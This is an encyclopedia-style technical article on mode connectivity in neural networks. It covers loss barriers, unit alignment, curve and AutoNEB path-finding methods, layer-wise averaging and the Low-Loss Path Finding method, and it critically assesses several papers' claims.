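# Mode connectivity between independently trained neural networks, and how their internal explanations vary

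## Trained networks, loss barriers and the explanations read from them

In machine learning, mode connectivity is the existence of a continuous path of well-performing neural networks between two networks trained separately. Two research groups independently found such paths for modern image networks in 2018, although earlier evidence had suggested that trained networks were isolated from one another. One of the two papers, *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018), describes curves that avoid the very bad networks on the straight line between two trained networks. The straight line alone suggests that each network sits in its own valley of low loss.

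The finding is also relevant to explaining how trained networks work. Researchers usually study the internals of one network from one training run. A second run may produce an equally good network with different internals, and researchers can use a path between the two to follow how an explanation changes from one to the other.

### Weights, loss and low-loss regions

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as an image or text, and returns an output that depends on x and on a list θ of adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights, and a large language model has many billions. If a network has D weights, every setting of the weights is a point in a D-dimensional space, and moving the network means changing its weights.

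The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on a dataset, averaged over the examples. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) puts the training loss of a well-trained ResNet, a common design of image network, at around 0.01.

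Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in many small steps, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program picks a batch of examples, computes the direction in weight space that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The randomness comes mostly from the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs with different seeds end at different points in weight space, usually with similar loss.

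A mode is a setting of the weights, reached by training, that has low loss. The cutoff for low loss is a choice. Tian and colleagues, like Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, fix a threshold c and define the low-loss region as the set of all weight settings whose loss L(θ) is at most c. This region depends on the dataset as well as on c, since a network can have low loss on its training examples and high loss on new ones. A path between modes θA and θB is a continuous function φ from the interval [0, 1] into weight space with φ(0) = θA and φ(1) = θB. The modes are connected at threshold c if some path between them stays entirely inside the region.

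The usual pictures of loss landscapes are a poor guide to whether two valleys are connected. They are two- or three-dimensional slices through a space that may have millions of dimensions, and Yao and colleagues point out that such slices miss the high-dimensional region. Two valleys that look separate in a slice may be joined by a low-loss path through dimensions the slice leaves out.

### The barrier on the straight line

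The simplest path is the straight line, and one number describes how bad it gets. The loss barrier between θA and θB is

B(θA, θB) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [ L((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − (1 − λ)L(θA) − λL(θB) ]

The subtracted terms give a straight line between the losses of the two networks, and B is the greatest height of the actual loss above that line. B cannot be negative, because the difference is zero at both ends. If B is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

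*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above. Other papers, including *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), subtract the mean of the two end losses instead. The two versions agree when both ends have the same loss. But if the loss rises linearly from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of 0 and the mean version gives 0.5. Some papers also replace the loss with the error rate, the share of wrong answers.

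"Close to zero" also needs a cut-off. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), researchers typically set it at the expected noise in the estimate of the loss. The paper also reports that the maximum is usually at the midpoint, λ = 0.5. This is convenient because researchers evaluate only a sample of points along the line. Kiss and colleagues use 25 points, and other groups use 11.

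A network with two hidden units is enough to show how a useless network can lie halfway between two perfect ones. Let

f(x) = v1·relu(w1·x) + v2·relu(w2·x)

where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Set w = v = (1, −1). Unit 1 is then active on positive inputs and unit 2 on negative ones, and f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Now swap the two units, so that w = v = (−1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, and f(x) is still x. Take two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, with target y = x and squared error as the loss. Both networks have loss 0. At the midpoint of the line every weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the network outputs 0 whatever the input. It misses both targets by 1, and its loss is 1.

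At position λ along the line, the weights are w = v = (c, −c) with c = 1 − 2λ, the network computes c²x, and the loss is (1 − c²)². The loss is 0 at both ends and 9/16 a quarter of the way along. It peaks at 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

These two networks compute the same function and differ only in the order of their units. *REPAIR* (2022) notes that in typical architectures one can reorder the units of any layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Bending the path does not help in this case. Any continuous path from w1 = 1 to w1 = −1 passes through w1 = 0, where only unit 2 can be active. One unit can cover positive inputs or negative inputs but not both, so the network gets one of the two examples wrong by 1 and the loss is at least 1/2. A third unit, inactive at both ends of the path, would remove the obstacle because it could cover either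 the positive or the negative inputs while the first two units switch roles.

Accuracy can also fall to chance between full-size networks. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and measured the test error along the line between them. For VGG-16, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, the error reached 90% in the middle, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The error peaked at 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a wider variant.

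### Unaltered, aligned and branched networks

Whether loss stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights depends heavily on how the networks were produced, and researchers do not always specify which kind of pair they mean.

Independently trained networks start from different random weights and share no checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of training). Unless they are altered after training, the straight line between two ordinary networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, as in the figures just given, and a low-loss path between them has to curve. Very wide networks may be an exception. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that, without any reordering of units, the merged network steadily improves as the two originals get wider, until it performs as well as they do.

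Researchers can also alter one of two independently trained networks before drawing the line between them. In the two-unit example, swapping the copy's units back makes the two lists of weights identical, so the barrier vanishes. Alignment does the same on a large scale, by searching for a change to network B, such as a reordering of its units, that makes its parts correspond to those of network A without changing B's function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, claimed the first straight low-loss line between large networks trained independently on challenging datasets, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests alignment on publicly available vision and language models. Kiss and colleagues call such pairs "aligned" and unaltered pairs "naïve". Alignment moves B to another point in weight space, so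 a low barrier between A and the aligned copy doesn't show that the barrier between A and the original B is also low.

Branched networks share the first part of their training, or a pretrained checkpoint, and are then trained separately. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used branching to find out when in training it becomes fixed where a network will end up. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders. Then they measured how far the error rate rose along the straight line between the two networks' final weights, and repeated this for different values of k.

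A small network for recognising handwritten digits passed even at k = 0, where the two copies share only their starting weights. Standard image networks passed only when the copies also shared the early part of training. After that point, the order of the data no longer affected which linearly connected region the network ended up in.

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) later qualified this picture in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*. They tested only the case k = 0 and found that the choice of optimiser can determine whether there is a large barrier. An eight-layer network with no nonlinear activation between its layers had a test-error barrier of 0.06 percentage points when trained with SGD. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, the barrier was almost 74 points.

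Kwok and colleagues removed the randomness altogether by giving both copies the same data in the same order, then made one small change to the weights of one copy. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the very start was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Starting from a common checkpoint makes a low barrier likely but does not guarantee it. Networks that shared a long pretraining were generally far more stable than networks trained from scratch, but on two language tasks the BERT model (an early language model) with the longest pretraining gave the largest barriers after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained network to a task. The group found a similar effect with OLMo, a larger model, on mathematics problems.

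Tian and colleagues criticize authors for presenting branched pairs as independent. Their example is an ImageNet result in which Garipov and colleagues joined two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Tian and colleagues make the same mistake when they cite the digit result of Frankle and colleagues as a fact about "independently trained modes", since those networks had the same starting weights.

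### What an explanation is about

Loss is a single number for the whole network. Explanations concern what goes on between input and output, and they come in several forms.

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One common method multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Another blanks out part of the input and records how much the output changes. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the pixels around the ears get the highest scores, the proposed explanation is that the network chose that label mainly because of the ears.

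Attention patterns are found in transformers, the design behind current language models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. For each position, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. These weights are the attention pattern, and the weight of position j for position i is proportional to exp(qi·kj/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might put a weight of 0.8 on "cat" when it processes "it". This weight shows only the proportion of the "cat" value in the average. It doesn't show what that value contained or whether any later layer used it, so it isn't enough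 to conclude that the network has worked out what the pronoun refers to.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. The usual test is to disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the network can still do the task, or to disable the circuit and see whether the ability disappears.

The two-unit network has circuits in a loose sense, with unit 1 handling positive inputs in the original and unit 2 handling them in the swapped copy. These two explanations contradict each other only because the units are labeled differently, and aligning the networks removes the conflict. Attributions to the input match without alignment, since the derivative of the output with respect to x is 1 in both networks.

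Some differences between networks' explanations can't be removed by reordering units. Suppose a network f(x1, x2) = a·x1 + b·x2 is trained to return x1, and x1 and x2 are equal in every example of the data. Any a and b with a + b = 1 give zero loss. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts here, so a − b keeps its initial value, which depends on the seed. One run may end at (a, b) = (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Every network on the straight line between them has zero loss, so the barrier is 0, but the attribution shifts along that line from x1 alone to x2 alone. Reordering units can't make the two trained networks match, because they depend on different inputs and would give different outputs if x1 and x2 differed.

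So two networks can have a barrier of zero between them and still work differently, at least in a case built for the purpose. Kwok and colleagues found a milder difference in trained networks, where pairs without a barrier still had measurably different internal activations. They suggest this is probably because such pairs can perform differently on individual examples.

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that perform about equally well on a task. A researcher who explains a single trained network is explaining one member of that set, selected by the random seed. The explanation may describe something the task requires of any good network, in which case it should recur under other seeds. It may also describe something specific to that training run.

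## Training a curve between two fixed networks

A low-loss path between two independently trained networks usually has to curve, and a space with millions of dimensions has too many possible curves to search by trial and error. The first methods that worked on modern image networks kept both networks fixed and trained the path between them by gradient descent.

### One trainable point

Garipov and colleagues add a single point. This point, m, is a third setting of the weights, and unlike the trained networks θA and θB it is free to move. The simplest path runs straight from θA to m and then straight on to θB:

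φ(t) = (1 − 2t)θA + 2t·m for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1/2

φ(t) = (2 − 2t)m + (2t − 1)θB for 1/2 ≤ t ≤ 1

The smooth alternative is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θA + 2t(1 − t)m + t²θB

The Bézier curve does not normally pass through m. Halfway along, it is at θA/4 + m/2 + θB/4. Both paths lie in the plane through θA, m and θB. Training a path means choosing m, which has as many entries as the network has weights.

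The natural quantity to minimise is the average loss per unit of length along the path:

∫ L(φ(t))·‖φ′(t)‖ dt / ∫ ‖φ′(t)‖ dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Here ‖φ′(t)‖ is the speed at which the path moves through weight space as t increases. This speed depends on m. A program that estimated the average from random points would have to draw them from a distribution that shifts whenever m moves, and the gradient would have to account for the shift. Garipov and colleagues therefore leave the speed out and minimise

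ℓ(m) = ∫ L(φ(t)) dt

which is the expected loss when t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution does not depend on m, so the gradient at one random t is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of ℓ. The two objectives are identical for a chain with two segments of equal length, and they came out nearly equal on all the curves the group trained.

In one training step, the program draws a random t and computes the weights φ(t). It runs a batch of examples through the network with those weights and finds the gradient of the loss, as in ordinary training. Then it multiplies that gradient by the coefficient of m in φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve, and moves m a small step in the opposite direction. θA and θB never change. An epoch (one pass through the data) usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

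For example, suppose a network has two weights and its loss is L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Let the curve's fixed ends be (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The straight line between them passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. If m starts at (0, 1), the Bézier curve is at (0, 1/2) when t = 1/2, and the gradient there in the y direction is −1.5. Moving m moves this point half as far, so the gradient for m is −0.75, and a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 moves m to (0, 1.075). Once m reaches (0, 2), the middle of the curve lies on the circle and the highest loss anywhere on the curve is 1/16.

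The objective is the average loss along the curve, so a short stretch of high loss could remain after training. Garipov and colleagues checked for this by evaluating 121 points along each path. The table gives the highest training loss they found. This loss includes a small penalty on large weights.

| Network and dataset | End networks | Straight line | Bézier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
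| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

Test error along the curves mostly stayed close to that of the networks at the ends. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it peaked at 26.1%, against 24.4% at the ends. The chain for the Wide ResNet was an exception. Its test error reached 10.38%, against 4.56% at the ends, even though its training loss barely rose.

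Low error alone would be weak evidence of a connection. In a network with relu units and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside a network), a path can shrink all the weights of θA to zero and then grow those of θB from zero. If the bias terms are scaled suitably, the predicted classes stay the same along each half of this path, except at zero. But the training loss rises sharply because the network becomes less confident. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction to show that their own curves are different. They also averaged the predictions of θA with those of a point on the ResNet-164 curve. From t = 0.4 onwards, this average performed as well as the average of the two end networks, so the curve passes through networks that make usefully different predictions.

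Training can find different curves between the same two networks. Two chains trained between one pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

### Bending a line with pivots

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, tried to minimize the highest loss along the path instead of the average. They used a method from computational chemistry called the nudged elastic band.

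The path is a chain of weight settings called pivots, p0 to pN+1, with the first fixed at θA and the last at θB. In the original mechanical picture, springs of stiffness k join neighbouring pivots, and the chain settles where

E = Σ L(pi) + (k/2) Σ ‖pi+1 − pi‖²

is smallest. This works poorly at any stiffness. With weak springs, the pivots slide down from the high ground and leave few points where the loss most needs measuring. Strong springs pull the chain straight, so that it cuts corners and can miss the highest point on the route. The nudged version separates the two forces. The loss can push a pivot only at right angles to the path, and the springs can move it only along the path. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked for every network, so they removed the springs and simply spaced the pivots out again at each iteration.

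Their automated version, AutoNEB, begins with a few pivots on the straight line. It optimises them for a thousand or more steps, then measures the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. It inserts a new pivot wherever the loss exceeds the interpolated value by at least 20% of the range of losses along the path. The group ran 14 of these cycles for each pair of networks, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. In a typical run with a 20-layer ResNet, the first four cycles cut the highest loss by a factor of five.

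A single run can still get stuck on a bad path. Draxler and colleagues worked around this by joining paths end to end. If one path connects A to B and another connects B to C, the combined path's maximum loss is no higher than the larger of the two paths' maxima. They trained ten networks per architecture from different random starting weights and connected one of them to the other nine. Then they repeatedly took the worst connection and looked for a detour through another pair. The published losses come from the resulting minimum spanning tree, the set of best connections found that links all ten networks.

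For the 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.0162 at the ends of the paths to 0.0324 at their highest points, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For a 100-layer DenseNet, a design with many shortcut connections, the loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss for a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.0428 to 0.2978. The networks differed in which test images they misclassified. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, these sets of images overlapped by at most 70% between any two networks.

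*Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026) adapts AutoNEB to networks that represent the quantum states of particles such as electrons. The loss is the energy of the state, and the main change to the method is to replace the ordinary gradient with one that accounts for how the weights affect the state.

### From curves to simplexes

A one-bend chain consists of two line segments that share the point m. A segment is the simplest case of a simplex, the shape made of all weighted averages of a set of corner points. Three corners give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron, and in general k + 1 corners in general position give a k-dimensional simplex:

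α0v0 + α1v1 + … + αkvk, where every αi ≥ 0 and the αi add up to 1

The program trains a simplex in the same way as a curve, except that it draws a random set of α's instead of a random t. It evaluates the network at that point and updates each trainable corner using the gradient multiplied by that corner's α. The training must also reward volume, because a simplex can reach low loss by collapsing onto a thin sliver around a curve.

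*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called Simplicial Pointwise Random Optimization. Tian and colleagues describe it as an extension of the curve method of Garipov and colleagues, and credit it with showing that low-loss points form a high-dimensional manifold, in effect a curved surface with many dimensions. On that account, a whole volume of low-loss networks can connect two networks, not just a single curve.

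### Aligned ends and flatter surroundings

The curve methods keep each network's units in their original order. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) reordered the units of θB before training the curve. In each layer, they measured how strongly every unit of θA correlates with every unit of θB on a sample of training images, and chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Then they trained a quadratic Bézier curve from θA to the reordered θB.

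Each combination of architecture and dataset had six networks, trained from different random starting weights and grouped into three separate pairs. TinyTen is a narrow ten-layer network, and GoogLeNet is much wider. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the pairs.

| Network and dataset | End networks | Worst point, unaligned curve | Worst point, aligned curve |
|---|---|---|---|
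| TinyTen, CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| TinyTen, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 72.9 |

Alignment removed most of the drop in every row. It also sped up training. For TinyTen on CIFAR-100, the aligned curve reached the unaligned curve's final training accuracy 100 epochs earlier, out of 250. Tatro and colleagues also tried optimising the order of the units together with the curve, but the results were not clearly better than with correlation matching. Even on unaligned curves, most units in the trained midpoint network corresponded to the units in the same positions in the end networks.

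Earlier work had found a barrier, even on trained curves, between networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. Aligning the two networks first also greatly reduced this barrier, which suggests that much of it came from the arbitrary order of the units.

Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, changed the objective instead. A curve may have low loss while points just beside it have high loss. Their method uses a cubic Bézier curve with two trainable points, m1 and m2:

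φ(t) = (1 − t)³θA + 3t(1 − t)²m1 + 3t²(1 − t)m2 + t³θB

The program trains the curve with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that already existed for training single networks. At each sampled t, it computes the gradient g of the loss and takes a short step uphill, to φ(t) + ρg/‖g‖ with ρ = 0.05. It then computes the gradient at this new point and uses that gradient to move m1 and m2. This pushes the curve towards regions where the loss is also low at nearby points.

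For a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the midpoint was 92.33%, compared with 92.07% for an ordinary curve. The gain was larger on corrupted images, reaching 6.09 percentage points under severe defocus blur. Some of that gain may come from sharpness-aware training in general rather than from the path, since the end networks had ordinary training and the paper does not compare the curve with end networks given sharpness-aware training. The evidence is also limited to one pair per architecture, and one set of figures is inconsistent. The paper reports a loss variance of 0.056 and a peak loss of 0.2851 along the ordinary ResNet-18 curve, but losses between 0 and 0.2851 cannot have a variance above about 0.020.

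A small vision transformer did worse, with its CIFAR-10 accuracy falling from about 87% at the ends to 77.3% at the midpoint. The ordinary curve was slightly lower, at 76.4%. Calatrava and colleagues suspect that the order of the attention heads differs between the two networks, but they did not test whether alignment removes the dip.

### Did the early methods join independent networks?

Tian and colleagues argue that neither of the 2018 methods reliably connects independently trained networks. Their own method, which is meant to do so, moves one network towards the other layer by layer.

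The first charge concerns the PyTorch script that Garipov and colleagues released, which produces branched networks by default. Its default seed is 1, so a user who runs it twice without changing the seed gets two networks with the same starting weights. The runs still diverge because the script doesn't seed all the randomness in the image processing. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and a third with seed 94. They compared the networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles. The similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 between the two default networks, but never exceeded 0.072 between the first default network and the third.

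It is unclear whether the published curves have the same flaw. Garipov and colleagues write that they trained the two ends from different random initialisations and ran all the curve experiments in TensorFlow, a different software library. But they also present the PyTorch repository as the code for reproducing their results. The script's default setting is not evidence of which seeds they used in 2018, so Tian and colleagues go too far when they state as fact that the published ResNet-158 curve joined nearby networks.

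In a more troubling direct test, they trained a curve between the first default VGG-16 and the one with seed 94. The training loss along it peaked above 1.15, whereas Garipov and colleagues had reported 0.04 for VGG-16. But this was a single pair, and one failed optimisation does not show that the method cannot join independent networks.

Garipov and colleagues trained no curve on ImageNet, so the ImageNet complaint rests on a misreading. They used ImageNet to test Fast Geometric Ensembling, a separate procedure that starts from one trained network, alternates between high and low learning rates, and averages the predictions of the networks it collects. Running it for five epochs from a pretrained ResNet-50 lowered the test error from 23.87% to 23.31%. The networks in this ensemble share a pretrained model by design, and the paper does not claim that they are independent. Tian and colleagues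 also use the name Fast Geometric Ensembling for the curve method, which may explain the confusion.

For AutoNEB, they ran the original code with its standard settings four times on the 20-layer ResNet. The highest training losses in the four runs were 0.519, 1.648, 0.542 and 1.541, so the "0.5 to 1.5" in their text slightly understates the upper end. A faster configuration did worse, with highest losses between 1.24 and 4.2. They compared these results with the published 0.0324, but that figure is an average taken after the search for detours, while their results are from single runs.

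The new runs don't refute the published result, but they make it doubtful that a single run usually succeeds, which the original paper's "typical" example suggests. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and the spanning tree needs only nine good paths. Those nine paths average 0.0324, which is too low for any of them to peak at 0.5, so at least nine runs must have succeeded. If only nine of the 45 did, a success rate of 20%, four failures in a row would happen about 41% of the time.

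The best independent check on the curve method comes from Tatro and colleagues, who used the procedure of Garipov and colleagues to train unaligned curves between networks with different random starting weights. At their worst points, the curves lost between 1.3 and 6.2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a straight line can fall to chance. These results are enough to reject the claim that the method works only for nearby networks, but they also show that an ordinary one-bend curve is not always flat. For a narrow network like TinyTen, whether such a curve connects two modes depends on how much extra loss one is willing to accept. Calatrava and colleagues also joined pairs they call independent, but they give neither the seeds nor the distance between the ends, so their curves can't show whether the method works for networks that are far apart.

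## Moving one network towards another layer by layer

Tian and colleagues proposed Low-Loss Path Finding as a more reliable alternative to the 2018 methods. It moves a copy of one network towards the other in thousands of small steps, rather than adjusting a whole curve between two fixed networks. Each step damages the copy slightly, and a little training repairs it before the next step. The sequence of repaired copies is the path. The method moves some layers before others, an idea that comes from experiments on averaging networks one layer at a time.

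### Averaging a single layer

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replaced one layer of a trained network with the average of that layer and the same layer in a second trained network. They kept the first network's other layers unchanged. The layer's barrier is the loss of the resulting network minus the mean loss of the two originals.

They tested this on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging the whole network gave a barrier of about 2.3 at the end of training, the level of random guessing. Averaging only one of the 21 sets of weights gave a barrier of at most 0.2, and for most sets it rounded to zero.

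The barrier builds up in the middle of the network. Averaging the five sets of weights nearest the input gave a barrier of 0.2, but averaging the first seven gave 1.4 and the first eleven gave 2.1. Averaging the four sets nearest the output gave 0.2, and averaging the last six gave 1.2. These two networks appear to have had the same starting weights but different data orders. Adilova and colleagues also found no single-layer barriers between ResNet18 networks with different starting weights, but averaging a group of layers near the input did produce a barrier when the learning rate was low.

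Language models were less regular. A small 12-layer GPT-style model mostly had no single-layer barriers. But in a version whose first and last layers shared the same weights, averaging the last layer alone did as much damage as averaging the whole network.

For networks with no nonlinear activation between layers, Adilova and colleagues prove that the squared loss is convex when one layer's weights move along a straight line and the other layers stay fixed. The network's error at position α on that line is E + αF, where E and F don't depend on α, so the loss is ‖E + αF‖². Its second derivative, 2‖F‖², cannot be negative. A convex function never rises above the linear interpolation between its end values, so there is no loss barrier along the line.

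However, one of those ends is a hybrid, with one layer from the second network and all the others from the first, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has low loss. Adilova and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss (1 − w1w2)², which is zero for both the network (0.5, 2) and the network (2, 0.5). Averaging both weights gives (1.25, 1.25), with a loss of 0.32. Averaging only the second weight, starting from the first network, gives (0.5, 1.25) and a loss of 0.14. But averaging only the first weight gives (1.25, 2) and a loss of 2.25, and replacing it completely with the second network's weight gives (2, 2) and a loss of 9. The loss rises from 0 to 9 along a convex curve, as the theorem requires, so this line is not a low-loss path.

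Something similar happened in a pair of vision transformers trained with different settings. Averaging the two networks' query, key and value weights in the first attention layer raised the training loss from near zero to 0.7, and fully replacing one network's weights there with the other's raised it to 3.9. A path that only swapped layers one by one would pass through such hybrids, so the rest of the network has to adjust to each change.

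Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020), in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, had already built paths with this kind of adjustment. Their method moves the first layer of network A to the first layer of network B, and recomputes A's second layer along the way so that its output changes as little as possible. If X holds the input examples, φ is the activation function and Y is the second layer's original output, the new second-layer weights W2 solve

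W2·φ(W1·X) ≈ Y

where W1 is the current first layer. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. The method then moves the second layer to B's and recomputes the third, and so on to the output. With more examples than units in a layer, the fit is usually only approximate.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy along the straight line again fell to chance. The layer-by-layer path, which changes each layer's weights in a straight line, averaged 87.6% test accuracy at its worst point, compared with 91.7% for the end networks. A one-bend chain trained by the method of Garipov and colleagues did better, at 91.3%.

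### Why averaging shrinks the weights

Mixing two unrelated networks also makes their weights smaller. Suppose a weight has the value X in one network and Y in the other, and treat these as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v. The variance of their average is

Var((X + Y)/2) = (Var X + Var Y)/4 = (v + v)/4 = v/2

When two networks have uncorrelated weights, each with variance v, averaging them halves the variance because positive values in one network partly cancel negative values in the other. If the weights were identical, the average would keep the full variance. At position t on the straight line between uncorrelated networks, the variance is ((1 − t)² + t²)v, which is smallest at the midpoint. Networks trained from different seeds have nearly uncorrelated weights. In a ResNet18 pair that Tian and colleagues compared, the cosine similarity was below 0.04 in every layer.

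Small weights make a network hard to train. In a simple layer with n inputs, the variance of each output is roughly n times the variance of the weights times the variance of the inputs. Standard initialisation sets the weight variance so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. If every layer's weights have half that variance, after ten layers without normalisation the signal's variance is about a thousandth of what it should be. Gradients also shrink as they pass back through the network.

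Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of 50 small digit-recognition networks (*Vanishing Variance Problem in Fully Decentralized Neural-Network Systems*, 2024). Each network started from its own random weights and repeatedly averaged them with those of eight neighbours. In the network they plotted, the variance of the layers' weights fell almost 50-fold in the first ten rounds, and accuracy stopped improving for a while. Rescaling every layer after each averaging removed the delay, and the networks reached 90% accuracy up to ten times sooner.

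The rescaling changes each weight w in a layer to

w′ = m + √(v/s)·(w − m)

where m is the mean of the layer's weights, s is their current variance and v is the variance they should have. The mean of a trained layer is usually close to zero, so the variance is roughly proportional to the squared distance of the layer's weights from the origin. All settings with the same variance therefore lie approximately on a sphere around the origin, which Tian and colleagues call a variance sphere. Two uncorrelated layers on this sphere are at right angles as seen from the centre, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is at only 71% of the radius. Rescaling pushes it back out to the surface.

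Restoring the variance is not enough to keep the loss low. Anokhin and Yarotsky also tried the arc cos(πt/2)X + sin(πt/2)Y, which has variance v at every t because cos² + sin² = 1. The arc did better than the straight line in smaller networks, but on VGG-16 accuracy fell to 10% along both.

### A small move, then a repair

Low-Loss Path Finding combines gradual movement, rescaling and training. Call the starting network P0, the target D and the current network Pi. Each round has four steps:

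1. Move the chosen layers of Pi a short way along the straight line towards D.
2. Rescale each of these layers to the variance it had in P0.
3. Train on a few batches, until the loss falls below a set limit or the number of batches reaches a maximum.
4. Rescale again, because training may have changed the variance. The result is Pi+1.

In the main ResNet18 runs, training stopped once the average loss over the last ten batches was below 0.04, or after about 200 batches. Tian and colleagues used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. They left out weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, because rescaling already controls their size. They also left out momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, because the repairs are small and local.

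Rescaling to P0's variances leads to D only if D has similar variances. Networks trained with the same settings from different seeds usually do, but RegNet, an image network, was an exception. In some layers, its variances differed up to threefold between the two ends of the path. Its test loss and accuracy varied more near the end of the path.

Moving all layers together works for LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, but on ResNet18 the moving network runs into a barrier and stops making progress. The method therefore moves layers in phases, and once a layer starts moving, it keeps moving in later phases. The phases usually go from the input to the output and take parallel branches one at a time.

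Tian and colleagues recommend this order based on their experiments, not theory. Anokhin and Yarotsky's method suggests a reason. A layer's weights are suited to the signals it receives from earlier layers. If the early layers move first, the later ones can still adapt to the new signals. If a later layer moved first, it would have to work with signals from the old early layers, and its inputs would change when those layers moved.

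The ResNet18 schedule follows the rule only loosely. It moves all layers together for 10,000 rounds, then only the first convolution, its normalisation layer and the output layer for 5,000. It then adds the remaining layers in order over another 20,000 rounds.

### Joining networks with different weight decay

Stronger weight decay usually gives a trained network smaller weights, which puts its layers on smaller variance spheres. The procedure above keeps the layers on the starting network's spheres, so it can't reach a target on smaller ones. Tian and colleagues add a second algorithm that moves a network towards the origin and trains it after each move. This algorithm doesn't correct the variance, since the aim is to shrink the weights, and it doesn't move the normalisation layers.

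The learning rate has to shrink along with the variance. Suppose normalisation follows a layer and all the layer's weights are multiplied by c. The network's output stays the same, but the gradient for those weights is divided by c. Relative to the weights, a training step is then 1/c² times as large. If the weights are halved, for example, the same learning rate turns them through roughly four times the angle. Multiplying the learning rate by c², which is also the factor by which the variance changes, cancels this effect. Tian and colleagues scale the learning rate by this factor.

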